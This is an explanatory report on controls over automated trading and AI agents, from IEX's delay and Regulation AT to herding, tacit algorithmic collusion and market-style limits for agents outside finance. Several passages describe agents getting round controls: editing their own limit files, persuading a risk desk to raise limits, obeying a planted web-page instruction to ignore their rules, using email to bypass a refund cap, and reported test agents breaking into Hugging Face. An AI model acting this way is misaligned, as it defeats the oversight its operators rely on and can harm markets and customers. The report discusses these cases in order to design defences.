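IEX's software changes the result because it tracks prices on other exchanges and can adjust quotes without going through the coil. Suppose a share's price changes on another exchange, and both the news and a fast trader's order reach IEX 200 microseconds later. The order then spends 350 microseconds in the coil. If the software detects the change in that time, it can move the stale quote before the order reaches it.

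IEX therefore relies on its own predictions, whereas a batch auction lets traders set the price by bidding against each other. If IEX's software wrongly predicts that a price is about to change, it may withdraw a quote that an investor could have traded against.

### The SEC's decisions on delays

The SEC had to reinterpret its own rules to accommodate IEX's delay. Exchanges usually may not let an order trade at a worse price than another exchange is displaying, but this protection covers only quotes that traders can access immediately. In 2005 the SEC had interpreted "immediate" to rule out any intentional delay, so other exchanges could have ignored IEX's prices.

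The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Automated Quotations Under Regulation NMS* (2016) allowed delays too small to impair access to a quote. According to the National Law Review, SEC staff considered a delay of up to one millisecond small enough because orders already took at least that long to travel between some trading centers. The SEC approved IEX as an exchange at the same time. The next year, to compete with IEX, another exchange proposed its own 350-microsecond delay, created by software instead of a coil (SEC, 2017).

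Delays that spare some traders have been more controversial. In October 2017 the SEC's staff approved a two-year trial of such a delay at the Chicago Stock Exchange. Markets Media's *SEC Approves CSX Speed Bump* (2017) reported that certain market makers could cancel their quotes immediately, while orders to trade against those quotes had to wait. The SEC soon put the approval on hold, and the trial never began. In February 2020 the SEC rejected a plan by another exchange, EDGA, to delay only orders that would trade against existing quotes.

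Six months later the SEC let IEX adjust publicly displayed share orders when the exchange's software predicted that the price would move against them. Citadel Securities, a large market maker, sued the SEC over the decision and lost in 2022.

The distinction between these decisions is thin. IEX delays everyone's messages equally, which looks fairer than exempting market makers, but its software can act during the delay for traders with quotes in the order book. This protects them much as an exemption would.

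### The dispute over options

In September 2025 the SEC approved a similar system for a new IEX options exchange. Under the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2025), market makers can choose to have IEX cancel or reprice their quotes when it expects a large enough price move against them. IEX bases this on its estimate of how a change in a share's price should affect each option on that share. The initial threshold is 0.1% of the option's price.

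Stale quotes are harder to avoid in options than in shares. US exchanges list about 11,000 shares but around 1.5 million options, and a change in one share's price may require a market maker to update hundreds or thousands of quotes.

Citadel Securities, which handles about 30% of US trading in options on shares, sued again. Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026) reported the company's argument that the rule favored "one sophisticated set of market participants". Citadel had also told the SEC that canceling quotes would harm investors. The SEC replied that investors "do not typically trade in microseconds" and that IEX would rarely cancel or reprice quotes, according to Global Trading, a trade publication.

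A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in May 2026. In *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Rosenbaum (2026) wrote for the court that investors lose more than $5 billion a year to latency arbitrage. That appears to be the worldwide estimate for shares, so it is weak evidence about losses in US options. Other evidence included letters from smaller market makers who said the practice harmed them, as Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026) reported. But these firms stood to benefit from the new rule, and Citadel stood to lose from it.

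The court deferred to the SEC on both the problem and the remedy, according to Notice & Comment's *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed*, so the judgment does not show that the system works. IEX planned to begin trading options on 2 October 2026, so there is not yet enough trading to judge the system by.

IEX has had a decade to attract share trading and handles a little over 2.5% of the US total, according to Markets Media's *IEX Moves Toward Q1 2026 Launch for Options Exchange*. This suggests limited demand for the delay, although new exchanges struggle to win customers for many reasons. Better prices on IEX also would not prove that investors as a whole had gained. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* summarizes a model by Brolley and Cimon in which a delay on one exchange concentrates better-informed traders on the faster one, where market makers may need to charge more to cover their losses.

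### Regulation AT

The CFTC's proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) addressed accidents rather than the speed race. The agency published it in December 2015, after the Flash Crash and Knight Capital's failure, and revised it in November 2016.

Regulation AT would have put duties directly on the firms that wrote the trading programs, unlike the SEC's Market Access Rule. Firms that used algorithms to trade for their own accounts would have had to register with the CFTC, run pre-trade controls and follow standards for developing and testing their software, according to Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* (2020). Other firms involved in a trade would have needed controls too.

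The most contentious part of Regulation AT would have let the CFTC demand a firm's source code, the instructions that make up its program, without a subpoena. A firm can challenge a subpoena in court before handing anything over. Source code can reveal a firm's whole trading strategy, so a leak could let rivals copy the strategy or trade against it.

Access to source code would also have done little to prevent the accidents that prompted the proposal. A regulator could have read all of Knight's new program without learning that one server was still running the old one. Source code is more useful for investigating suspected manipulation afterward, when the CFTC has time to get a subpoena.

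The case for testing standards was stronger, because testing all eight servers could have exposed the fault at Knight. But trading firms objected to the proposal more broadly. The law firm Davis Polk, in *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*, described significant concerns about the proposal's "expansive and prescriptive requirements".

On 25 June 2020 the CFTC voted 3–2 to withdraw Regulation AT, according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020). In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the CFTC rejected mandatory registration, detailed risk-control rules, and access to source code without a subpoena.

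The CFTC adopted three principles for futures exchanges that December, set out in its *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021). An exchange must have rules for its traders that are meant to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading. It must run its own pre-trade controls on all electronic orders, and it must promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption. The principles cover orders typed by a person as well as automated ones.

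Critics thought this added little. A statement published with the original proposal, the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2020), pointed out that a regulation also based on broad principles already required exchanges to have risk controls.

Still, putting the controls at the exchange has advantages. They cover every order, including those from firms that would have avoided registering. A trader who dislikes the limits also has fewer alternatives than in the share market, because a futures contract such as the E-mini trades on only one exchange. But an exchange can't see how a firm tests its software or whether it has updated all its servers. In the EU, RTS 6 requires firms to test their algorithms, as Regulation AT would have done.

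### Whether limiting the damage is enough

Defenders of fast trading argue that it makes trading cheaper for investors. Early research described in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* supports them, finding that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. But Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, as computers replaced people. The evidence for automating trading is therefore good, but it is much weaker for making automated trading a few microseconds faster.

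Extra speed can help, because market makers who update their quotes sooner lose less on stale ones. In a model by Menkveld and Zoican, also summarized in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?*, a faster exchange raises trading costs only when news is frequent compared with orders from ordinary investors.

Others may accept that the race is wasteful but think regulators should concentrate on accidents. Paying an extra 53 pence on a £10,000 trade does an investor little harm, while Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes. Redesigning every exchange would also be a large and uncertain project.

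The weakness of this view is that the race gives firms a reason to trim their pre-trade checks, since they can gain speed by doing so, as the CFTC warned. If the winner of a typical race leads by 5 to 10 microseconds, a firm whose check takes 10 microseconds longer than its rival's will usually lose. With batches every tenth of a second, a check that took a millisecond would make an order miss its batch only 1% of the time, so firms could run more thorough checks with little disadvantage.

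Even so, batch auctions would not reduce the pressure to automate. The tenth-of-a-second batches that Budish and colleagues suggested are far too short for a person to read and approve an order. If approval took two seconds, batches would have to last 20 seconds, 200 times as long, for nine orders in ten to be approved in time. A market maker that quotes thousands of securities would also need far more staff than its automated rivals if people had to approve its orders.

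## AI agents in financial markets: what existing limits catch and miss

Conventional trading programs follow rules that people wrote in advance. An AI agent built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, can read the news, form a view and choose a trade that nobody programmed. The existing checks still work on its orders because they apply to the order itself, however the sender chose it. They are much less useful when many agents cause harm together while each stays within its own limits.

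### How much agents trade on their own

In late 2026 many financial firms use AI agents, but very few let them trade. The best evidence comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank ran with the FCA. It drew 196 responses, 105 of them to the full questionnaire. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe the firms that responded, not the whole sector.

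Of the firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 46% let agents act within set restrictions and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. Only 2%, about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that, even counting future plans, fewer than 10% expected agents to make high-impact decisions such as executing trades.

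Press coverage of a June speech by Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, also reported that 52% of finance firms already use agentic AI. The figure is not in the speech. It comes from a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, as Seers correctly reported in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. In the center's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the 52% combines 29% of firms that were still piloting agents with 23% that had gone further. The survey covers banks, fintechs and other firms around the world, and four of their five most common uses of AI were back-office work, so the figure is weak evidence of how many firms use agents for trading.

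ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) counted 836 uses of AI at EU firms, of which ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. About 17% of the 836 uses involved agents, mostly for internal work. This count can understate AI's importance, since one program may trade billions of euros, but it is not evidence that agents are common in trading.

*AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, found that AI had become more embedded in firms' processes but did not yet operate autonomously in the market, according to Lambert's *AI in Markets* (2026). JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Human traders told Risk.net that agentic traders were "a long way off" (St. Clair,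 2026), but they have an obvious interest in believing this because such agents could replace them.

Researchers have gone further than firms in letting AI agents choose trades. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) identifies 80 studies that let an LLM-based system choose trades and then measured the results, usually on past data or in a simulation. Only 47 reported explicit trading costs. A strategy that earns 0.05% on each trade before costs loses money if trading costs 0.08%, so these studies are weak evidence that a firm would profit from giving an agent control.

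Speed also limits where agents can compete. An LLM that takes even a second to answer can't win races decided by 5 to 10 microseconds. Agents are more likely to choose what a fund should hold and leave a faster, simpler program to send the orders. Competition forced market makers to remove human approval, but it does not yet force funds to do so, because a person could approve a few such choices a day.

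### Keeping the check outside the model

Suppose an agent wants to sell 50,000 shares at $40 but misreads a document and orders the sale of 5 million, worth $200 million instead of $2 million. If the broker-dealer's credit threshold is $10 million, its systems reject the order. They would reject the same order from a tired trader or an ordinary program, and nobody needs to know why the agent made the mistake.

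This is a considerable advantage, because firms often don't understand the AI they use. Only 24% of firms in the UK survey said they had a deep understanding of outside suppliers' systems, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about security, according to 凤凰网.

The check on an AI agent's trades has to be outside the model. An instruction to the agent such as "never sell more than $10 million a day" is closer to a soft warning than to a hard block, because an LLM reads it as text, along with the news, emails and web pages it uses to choose trades. The agent may misapply the limit or lose track of what it has already sold. Somebody could also publish a web page that tells the agent to ignore its instructions.

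A safer design lets the agent fill in only a fixed form with the security, the quantity, the price and whether to buy or sell. A separate program calculates the order's value from its own price data, adds it to the day's running total, and rejects the order if the total is too high or the price is missing. Only this program has the password for the broker-dealer's systems, so the agent can't send an order any other way. The broker-dealer then runs its own checks, which the Market Access Rule requires it to control.

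Xia and colleagues describe a similar division in research systems, where one part of the software reasons about trades and another turns its decisions into orders within risk limits. But separate software is not enough if the agent has permission to change it. Citigroup's traders repeatedly changed one control without the required approval, and an agent could change a limit in seconds if it is stored in a file the agent can edit.

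An agent could also ask for a higher limit, for example by emailing the risk desk a convincing explanation of why today's trading is unusual. The person who decides should check the facts independently of the agent. Another simple protection is to limit the agent's money. An agent with $1 million in an account that does not allow borrowing, short selling or derivatives can't lose more than $1 million.

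Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued in 2024 that trading algorithms need internal stop limits and outside human oversight, including a kill switch. He also said that the manager who chose a complex program should be responsible for the harm it causes, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. This responsibility would give managers a reason to install checks, but it and the checks both deal with one firm at a time.

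### Many agents selling at once

Imagine 100 firms whose agents each buy or sell about $10 million of shares a day, well below a limit of $50 million. If the agents decide independently, most of the sales meet purchases by other agents. If they tend to reach the same decision, the sales add up. The typical size of their combined net trade is

s × √(N × (1 + (N − 1) × r))

where s is the typical trade of one agent, N is the number of agents and r is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 for independent decisions to 1 for identical ones. With 100 agents and $10 million each, this gives:

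| Correlation between agents | Typical net trade of all 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million |
| 0.1 | $330 million |
| 0.3 | $554 million |
| 1 | $1,000 million |

A correlation of only 0.1 between agents' trades more than triples the pressure on prices. Each firm's records look the same at every level of correlation in the table, so a firm will not discover the problem by testing its own agent, however carefully. Tightening the limits on each firm would also cut trading sharply. With a correlation of 0.3, every agent would have to trade less than $2 million a day, instead of $10 million, to bring the combined trade back to $100 million.

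Agents might behave alike because they share a supplier. In the UK survey, the three largest providers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of provider relationships, according to Lewis Silkin. But two funds that use the same model may give it different data and goals, and one may buy what the other sells. The share of firms using a model therefore does not measure how similarly they trade.

Some evidence suggests that LLMs would make markets calmer. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) put LLMs into the kind of experimental market where people often create price bubbles. The models relied more than people do on what the asset was worth, and large bubbles did not appear. This held when the researchers changed the asset's dividends or let the models repeat the experiment. But the strategies the models wrote also varied less than people's. A shared strategy is good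 for an individual investor if it is sensible, but dangerous for the market if it is wrong.

Even agents that reason correctly can follow each other. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $110 or $90, and each agent has its own evidence, which is right 70% of the time. Two agents have evidence for $90 and sell. A third has evidence for $110, but after taking the two sales into account, it values the share at $96. If everyone knows that the sellers had evidence, the price has already fallen to about $93, so the third agent buys. If other traders think there was only a 10% chance that each seller had evidence, the price is still about $99, so the third agent sells despite its own evidence for $110.

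The absence of bubbles in an experiment doesn't rule out herding, where traders copy each other. Herding depends on both the agents and how quickly prices reflect what the agents know.

*Project Logos* (2026) is a simulated market for comparing portfolio managers that use LLMs with managers that follow fixed rules, under the same conditions. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, announced it in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Researchers will observe how each manager interprets information, divides its money between assets and responds to constraints, and what makes the managers' decisions more or less alike.

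Comparing the LLMs with fixed rules matters because bad news might lead all the managers to sell. If the LLMs' decisions are no more correlated than the others', the news is enough to explain the correlation. If they are much more correlated, the researchers can vary the agents' design to find out why. According to BIS, the project will also examine stress and test ways to change the agents' behavior. A simulated market can more easily show that herding is possible than how often it would happen in a real market.

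### High prices without an agreement

Trading programs may also learn to avoid competing with each other. 凤凰网 describes a simulation from the Wharton School, a US business school, in which AI programs traded with one another. The programs could gradually arrive at manipulated prices without communicating, by repeatedly reacting to each other's trades.

An invented example shows how this could work. Two market-making programs, A and B, evenly split 1,000 shares a minute of trading with investors. Both keep a four-cent gap between their buying and selling prices and earn two cents a share, so each makes $10 a minute. If A narrows its gap to three cents, it wins all the trading and makes $15 a minute. After one minute, B responds by narrowing its own gap to one cent for ten minutes, and A matches it, so each makes $2.50 a minute. Compared with keeping the four-cent gap, A earns $5 more in the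 first minute and $75 less over the next ten.

A program that learns by trial and error can learn to keep the gap wide without any concept of collusion. In Q-learning, a common method, the program keeps a score for each action in each situation. After every action, it raises or lowers that action's score based on the profit it made and the best score among the actions now available. Narrowing the gap leads to a price war, so that action ends up with a low score and A's program stops choosing it. B's program can learn the same thing. Investors then pay two cents a share instead of half a cent, which costs them an extra $15 a minute.

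A program can also wrongly conclude, by chance, that a wide gap is more profitable. Suppose narrowing the gap would earn an extra $5 a minute on average, but luck typically moves the result up or down by about $100. The first attempt will look like a mistake about 48% of the time. If the program then rarely tries again, it may keep the wide gap for a long time, even though no rival would have punished it for narrowing the gap.

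Pre-trade controls miss both cases because every quote has an ordinary price and size. Price bands miss them too, since prices don't move suddenly. Laws against price fixing usually depend on an agreement or some contact between the firms, and here there is neither.

Collusion is harder with more competitors. If five programs in the example all keep the wide gap, each earns only $4 a minute, so the first to narrow it gains $11. The price war then costs each program only $3 a minute, so it must last about four minutes to make the cut unprofitable. With two programs, it takes less than a minute. A new firm that ignores the pattern could also win most of the trading. The danger is therefore greatest where a few firms dominate, as they did in the London races.

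A regulator could test for this before a program trades by placing it in a simulated market with a rival that narrows its prices, then observing whether the program competes normally or starts a costly price war. This test would reveal retaliation but could miss the unlucky learner, which needs a separate test of whether it responds to an easy chance to profit.

### The Bank of England's position

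The Bank of England became more concerned between 2025 and 2026. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Three months later, the committee criticized the Bank and the FCA for a "wait-and-see approach" (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*). The Bank disagreed and said it was already running simulations focused on herding when markets fall (Reuters, 2026).

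Breeden (2026) went further in *Agents of change* on 30 June, saying that existing frameworks did not anticipate autonomous agents and that relying on a person to approve everything an agent does "is unlikely to be realistic". Even when speed is not a problem, an agent may make too many decisions for people to check properly. If one agent makes 300 decisions a day, checking them for three minutes each takes 15 hours. Checking them for five seconds each takes only 25 minutes, but reviewers are then likely to approve mistakes, as Citigroup's trader did.

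Breeden also said the simulation work could explore whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. On governance frameworks, she said only that better ones "may be needed". Seers took the speech as a signal that the Bank wanted rules specifically for AI, which is a reasonable reading but goes further than Breeden did.

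She also raised the possibility of building public goals into agents' objectives. An agent might, for example, lose points for selling heavily into a falling market. This could reduce herding, but a firm that gave its agent such a goal would sell later than its rivals and at worse prices. The approach would probably need a rule that bound all firms, for the same reason that careful broker-dealers needed one to end naked access.

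In September, the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026). In November, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten market liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026). Two weeks later, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said recent incidents had shown how hard it was to control individual agents and the way groups of them interact.

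In November, the Financial Policy Committee took a more measured view than some of these warnings. It considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions still limited, and wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority. According to Business Quarter, it also recognized that agents could cause market stress even if each did exactly what its owner intended. Controls at individual firms therefore cannot be the whole solution.

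International work has focused on individual firms. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from many countries, began a consultation on responsible AI adoption in June. According to Seers, it said agents posed a distinct challenge to human oversight. By November, Business Quarter had described 12 FSB practices covering management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. These could keep a badly tested agent from reaching the market, but better management at each of 100 firms would not necessarily stop them all from selling at the same time.

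### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

Technology-neutral rules apply to an activity, such as sending orders, whatever tool a firm uses. The FCA thinks its existing rules are enough for now. In October it told Parliament that it was not asking for new powers over AI, and it published examples of good practice without proposing new rules, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*.

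There are good arguments for this position. Limits on size and price already cover agents. So few agents trade today that a regulator writing special rules would have to guess what problems agents will cause. AI is also hard to define. If a strict rule covered LLMs but not other programs, firms could switch to a program just outside the definition. The fund's program in the Flash Crash followed a simple formula, so a rule limited to AI would not have covered it.

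Some rules, such as the ban on spoofing, depend on a person's intent. If a program learns by trial and error that placing and canceling large orders is profitable, nobody at the firm may have intended to mislead anyone. A regulator can still punish the firm for poor controls but may struggle to prove manipulation.

Regulators may also lack the power to act when no single firm is at fault. The AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, asks in *AI in Capital Markets* whether authorities need further powers for cases where interactions between models disrupt the market. The FCA's plans suggest it also sees gaps. It intends to develop a framework for agents' identity, authority and accountability, and wants firms to report serious near-misses as well as failures, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

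The evidence favors keeping the rules on individual orders technology-neutral, because those rules work equally well on agents. The evidence does not show that the rules on collective behavior are adequate. They were inadequate in 2010, before LLMs existed, and the price-based halts regulators have added since act only after prices have moved. A new rule could address this without mentioning AI, by measuring how closely all automated traders follow each other.

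### What a halt based on behavior would need to see

A circuit breaker needs only a price, but a halt that responds to agents' behavior would also need information about which orders come from agents, which model each agent uses and for whom it trades. EU and UK rules already require trading firms to be able to identify the algorithm behind an order, but someone would have to combine that information across firms and venues during trading, because next-day reports would arrive too late.

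The system would then have to measure whether agents were acting unusually alike. If 100 independent agents are trading and each is equally likely to buy or sell, about 50 will sell, and the number will usually be within five of that. If 80 sell, chance is not a plausible explanation, but they might all be reacting to bad news. The system should therefore compare them with other traders. If 78% of the others are also selling, the agents are probably reacting to the same news. If only half are, the agents may share a fault, or they may have understood the news first.

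Frequent checks create false alarms. A system that checked 2,000 stocks every minute of a 390-minute trading day would make 780,000 checks. Even if it raised an alarm only when about 70 of the 100 agents were selling, it would raise roughly 25 false alarms a day by chance. A stricter threshold would reduce these but would miss some real herding.

Counting the sellers is not enough either. If 80 agents each sell $10 million, the market can easily absorb the $800 million when buy orders total $2 billion, but not when they total $200 million. The system therefore needs to compare the agents' sales with the buy orders, a measurement that was missing on 6 May 2010. It also needs data on how much more the agents plan to sell, which only their owners could provide.

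Stopping every agent could make a sell-off worse, since some may be buying. It might be better to slow sales from the group that is behaving abnormally and leave its offers to buy in place. If many firms have received the same faulty update from a supplier, the regulator could instead stop all agents using that version.

Agents could also learn to expect such a halt and sell before it happens, as traders do in models of the magnet effect. Firms would have a reason to hide their agents, for example by having an employee click "send" and reporting the order as human. ESMA's view that trading can count as algorithmic even if a trader approves each order would close that loophole if someone could check what the employee had really decided.

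## Proposals to limit AI agents outside finance in the same way

Companies also use AI agents to answer customers, buy supplies and write software. Some researchers want to limit these agents with tools from securities markets, such as circuit breakers, caps on running totals and checks for duplicates. The tools suit an agent that makes payments, because a payment resembles an order, but they are much less useful for an agent that makes judgments.

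### Circuit breakers and delays for groups of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues propose circuit breakers for a future economy in which large numbers of agents hire and pay one another. The Google DeepMind researchers think such a network could become much more capable than any single agent in it, without anyone planning it. They would keep the agents in a "sandbox", a controlled market whose operators define and monitor every connection to the outside world.

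The circuit breakers would respond to signs of trouble such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new software tools unusually fast. The mildest response would be to make transactions more expensive or to cap how often the fastest agents can act. The most severe would be to pause all non-essential activity. The agents could resume full operation only after someone had identified the kind of problem and, if necessary, contained it.

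US share trading, by contrast, resumes 15 minutes after a 7% fall even if nobody understands the cause. Waiting for an explanation is safer if a fault is still spreading, but it could take hours, and people who relied on the agents would be without them in the meantime. The thresholds would also be hard to choose. Regulators had decades of share prices to study and still sometimes chose badly, as China's did in 2016. An agent economy does not exist yet, so nobody knows what normal activity in one would look like.

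*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a problem that could arise sooner. Consumers' agents might shop for energy or insurance among a few similar suppliers. When one supplier cuts its price slightly, all the agents switch to it at once. It raises its price because of the surge, so they all leave for the next-cheapest supplier, which then raises its price too.

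Reid and colleagues propose a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, which would give suppliers and regulators time to respond when many agents act at once. Suppose four energy suppliers have 25,000 customers each, and one cuts its price but can serve only 10,000 more. If agents switch all 75,000 of the other suppliers' customers to it that day, it can't serve 65,000 of them. If the delays spread the switches evenly over 30 days, 2,500 customers arrive each day, and the supplier has four days to raise its price before it runs out of capacity.

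A delay of exactly one day for everyone would help less. All 75,000 switches would still take effect together unless the supplier could see them in advance and the agents could cancel them.

Reid and colleagues also propose monitoring the whole population of agents, for example by measuring how many switch suppliers at the same time, and slowing or pausing them when too many act together. For the related danger that agents use up a shared resource, they recommend keeping the trigger secret so that agents can't game it. Secrecy should weaken the magnet effect, because it is hard to rush ahead of an unknown threshold. But agents could learn the approximate threshold after a few halts, and a company that lost business in a halt would find it hard to check whether the halt was justified.

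### One agent that issues refunds

Limits on a single agent are simpler and draw on familiar practice. In *Why Agentic AI Needs Controls*, Palacio argues that agents should have the same internal controls that financial information systems have long used to prevent fraud and protect assets. In *Useful Is Not Governable*, the blogger meelod starts from Knight Capital's failure and lists regulated markets' order-size limits, credit limits and duplicate checks as examples to follow.

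Suppose a retailer's agent can issue refunds. A fault makes it issue ten mistaken refunds of $200 each minute, and an employee notices after 30 minutes. By then it has issued 300 refunds, and the retailer has lost $60,000. How much a control would have saved depends on whether the agent was refunding one order again and again or paying 300 different customers:

| Control | Loss if the agent repeats one refund | Loss if it pays 300 different customers |
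|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| $250 cap on each refund | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| $5,000 cap on the day's total | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Duplicate check | $200 | $60,000 |
| Daily cap and duplicate check | $200 | $5,000 |

The cap on each refund makes no difference because every refund is an ordinary size. Lowering it to $100 would stop the faulty refunds but also block every genuine refund above $100. The cap on the total stops the agent after 25 refunds, or two and a half minutes. The duplicate check lets the first refund through and blocks the other 299, but it wouldn't catch the fault if each refund went to a different customer.

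A $5,000 daily cap suits only a small retailer. A retailer that normally refunds $40,000 a day would reach it every morning, and its staff would soon raise the cap or turn it off. If they raised it to $60,000, a fault that began after $20,000 of genuine refunds could still cost $40,000. A cap over a shorter period works better. If the normal $40,000 is spread evenly over ten hours, refunds come to $4,000 an hour, and a cap of $8,000 in any 60 minutes would limit the loss from this fault to $8,000.

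A delay can prevent more losses than a cap. Reid and colleagues recommend "clearance periods", during which people can still intervene before a transaction becomes final. If the retailer holds each refund for an hour, the employee who notices the fault after 30 minutes can cancel all 300, and the retailer loses nothing. Customers with genuine claims wait an extra hour, which few would mind, whereas an hour's delay would ruin a market maker. Companies outside finance can therefore often use a control that high-speed traders cannot.

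### Decisions with nothing to measure

Suppose the retailer lets an agent choose its strategy. The agent could close half the shops, which would cost $2 million in payments to landlords but lose $30 million a year in profitable sales. It could also build a warehouse that costs $20 million and saves the company. A $5 million spending cap would allow the closures and block the warehouse. If the agent does nothing while a rival takes the retailer's customers, it spends no money, so no spending cap could prevent the mistake.

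The company would also struggle to tell that the strategy was wrong. Reid and colleagues observe that agents work well in software development because errors show up quickly and a program can check the results. A long-term plan can't be checked against a correct answer, and early errors compound at every later step. If sales fall two years after the shops close, the cause could be the strategy or a recession. A circuit breaker triggered by falling sales would stop the agent long after the shops had closed.

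The retailer could still block the agent from ending leases or dismissing staff without approval. But people would then decide whether to carry out the strategy, and the agent would only advise them. A company might choose its strategy once a year, so a retailer whose board spends a week on the decision is at almost no disadvantage to a rival whose agent decides in a minute.

An agent is harder to control when it makes thousands of quick decisions whose harm is difficult to measure. meelod gives the examples of screening job applicants, deciding on benefits and summarizing medical records, where the harm may be slow and spread over many people, and there is no equivalent of a price band. If an agent rejects 5,000 job applications a day, people can't review them all properly, and no running total shows whether the rejections were fair.

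meelod accepts this objection but replies that finance still supplies good questions, such as who owns each limit and which failures are unacceptable even if they are rare. That is true, but a list of questions can't stop a faulty agent. If a company can neither measure the harm nor review the decisions, it has no market limit to copy. The better choice may then be one that meelod also mentions, which is not to use the agent for that job.

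### The other conditions behind the market limits

Market limits depended on other conditions besides a measurable quantity. Every order had to pass through a point where it could be blocked, firms or exchanges could cap or reverse some of the harm, and they could stop a program fairly safely. A registered firm was also responsible for each order, and its competitors had to follow the same rule.

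It is harder to route all of an AI agent's actions through one checkpoint. A share order can reach a US exchange only through a broker-dealer, but an agent with email, a web browser and a company's passwords can act through many channels. A refund agent that has reached its cap could still email customers promises of store credit, and those emails would not pass through the payment system.

In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), researchers at the bank Santander's AI lab, present a control system for groups of AI agents in finance. The design explicitly assumes that every important action passes through a gate that can block it, and they advise a bank to narrow or reject the design if important actions bypass the gate. AI agents have already exceeded their limits. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI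 was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The gate therefore has to work against agents that try to get around it as well as those that make mistakes.

A company can close some of the other routes, but each one it closes makes the agent less useful. Companies usually face pressure to open more routes instead. As meelod describes, someone connects a database, someone else adds a tool, and then someone automates the final click because the manual step feels slow. Each change looks reasonable, but nobody reviews everything the agent can now do. A company could require that review whenever it gives an agent a new permission, much as ESMA suggests retesting a trading algorithm when its limits change.

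The gate also has to check the current limit. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorizes an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent negotiates for several days but checks its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The purchasing system would block the purchase if it compared the price with the current limit before the deal became final.

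Without that check, the company may be unable to reverse the deal, because the seller can rely on it and ship the goods. After the Flash Crash, exchanges could cancel trades because settlement took three days, but a company can't recall confidential data once another company has received it. Caps on running totals also don't protect against a single disastrous action. If an agent can delete the only copy of a company's customer records, a limit of one deletion a day won't prevent the loss. meelod would divide an agent's possible actions into those it may only propose, those it may prepare, those it may carry out with approval, and those it may not take at all. Irreversible actions belong in the last two groups.

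Stopping an agent can cause harm too. Suppose an agent is replacing an order for 500 parts with a cheaper one. If a kill switch stops it after it places the new order but before it cancels the old one, the company receives 1,000 parts. The agent may also have delegated work to other agents, which continue after it stops. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the stopping mechanism to track every task an agent has started or passed on, and they want a safe way to resume if the stop turns out to be unnecessary.

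Some people want governments to control kill switches for AI systems. The Governance Institute, an Australian professional body, argues that a kill switch law, as proposed in the United States, would not solve the problem on its own and that shutting down an AI system should be a last resort. ABI Research's *License to Kill* leaves open whether kill switches can cope with increasingly capable agents, partly because someone could misuse the switch. Both concerns are reasonable, but they apply mainly to shutting down a whole AI system. A retailer takes a much smaller risk by stopping its own refund agent after $5,000 of refunds.

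The accountable firm is easy to identify when a retailer runs its own agent, but not when agents from many owners meet online. Tomašev and colleagues would give each agent an unforgeable identity linked to a legally responsible owner. The link would extend to any agents that agent helped create. But they could require this only inside their sandbox. Anyone can download OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and run it on the open internet. Reid and colleagues point out that no authority there can issue identities to everyone or order a shutdown.

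Even if every agent has a known owner, several agents can together cause harm for which none of them is individually responsible. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues cite a mathematical result showing that it is extremely hard to check whether a system of sequential decisions is free of such gaps in responsibility. They conclude that a bank must monitor its agents while they work, as well as test them in advance. A law could avoid much of this problem by making a company responsible for whatever its agents do, just as a broker-dealer is responsible for its customers' orders.

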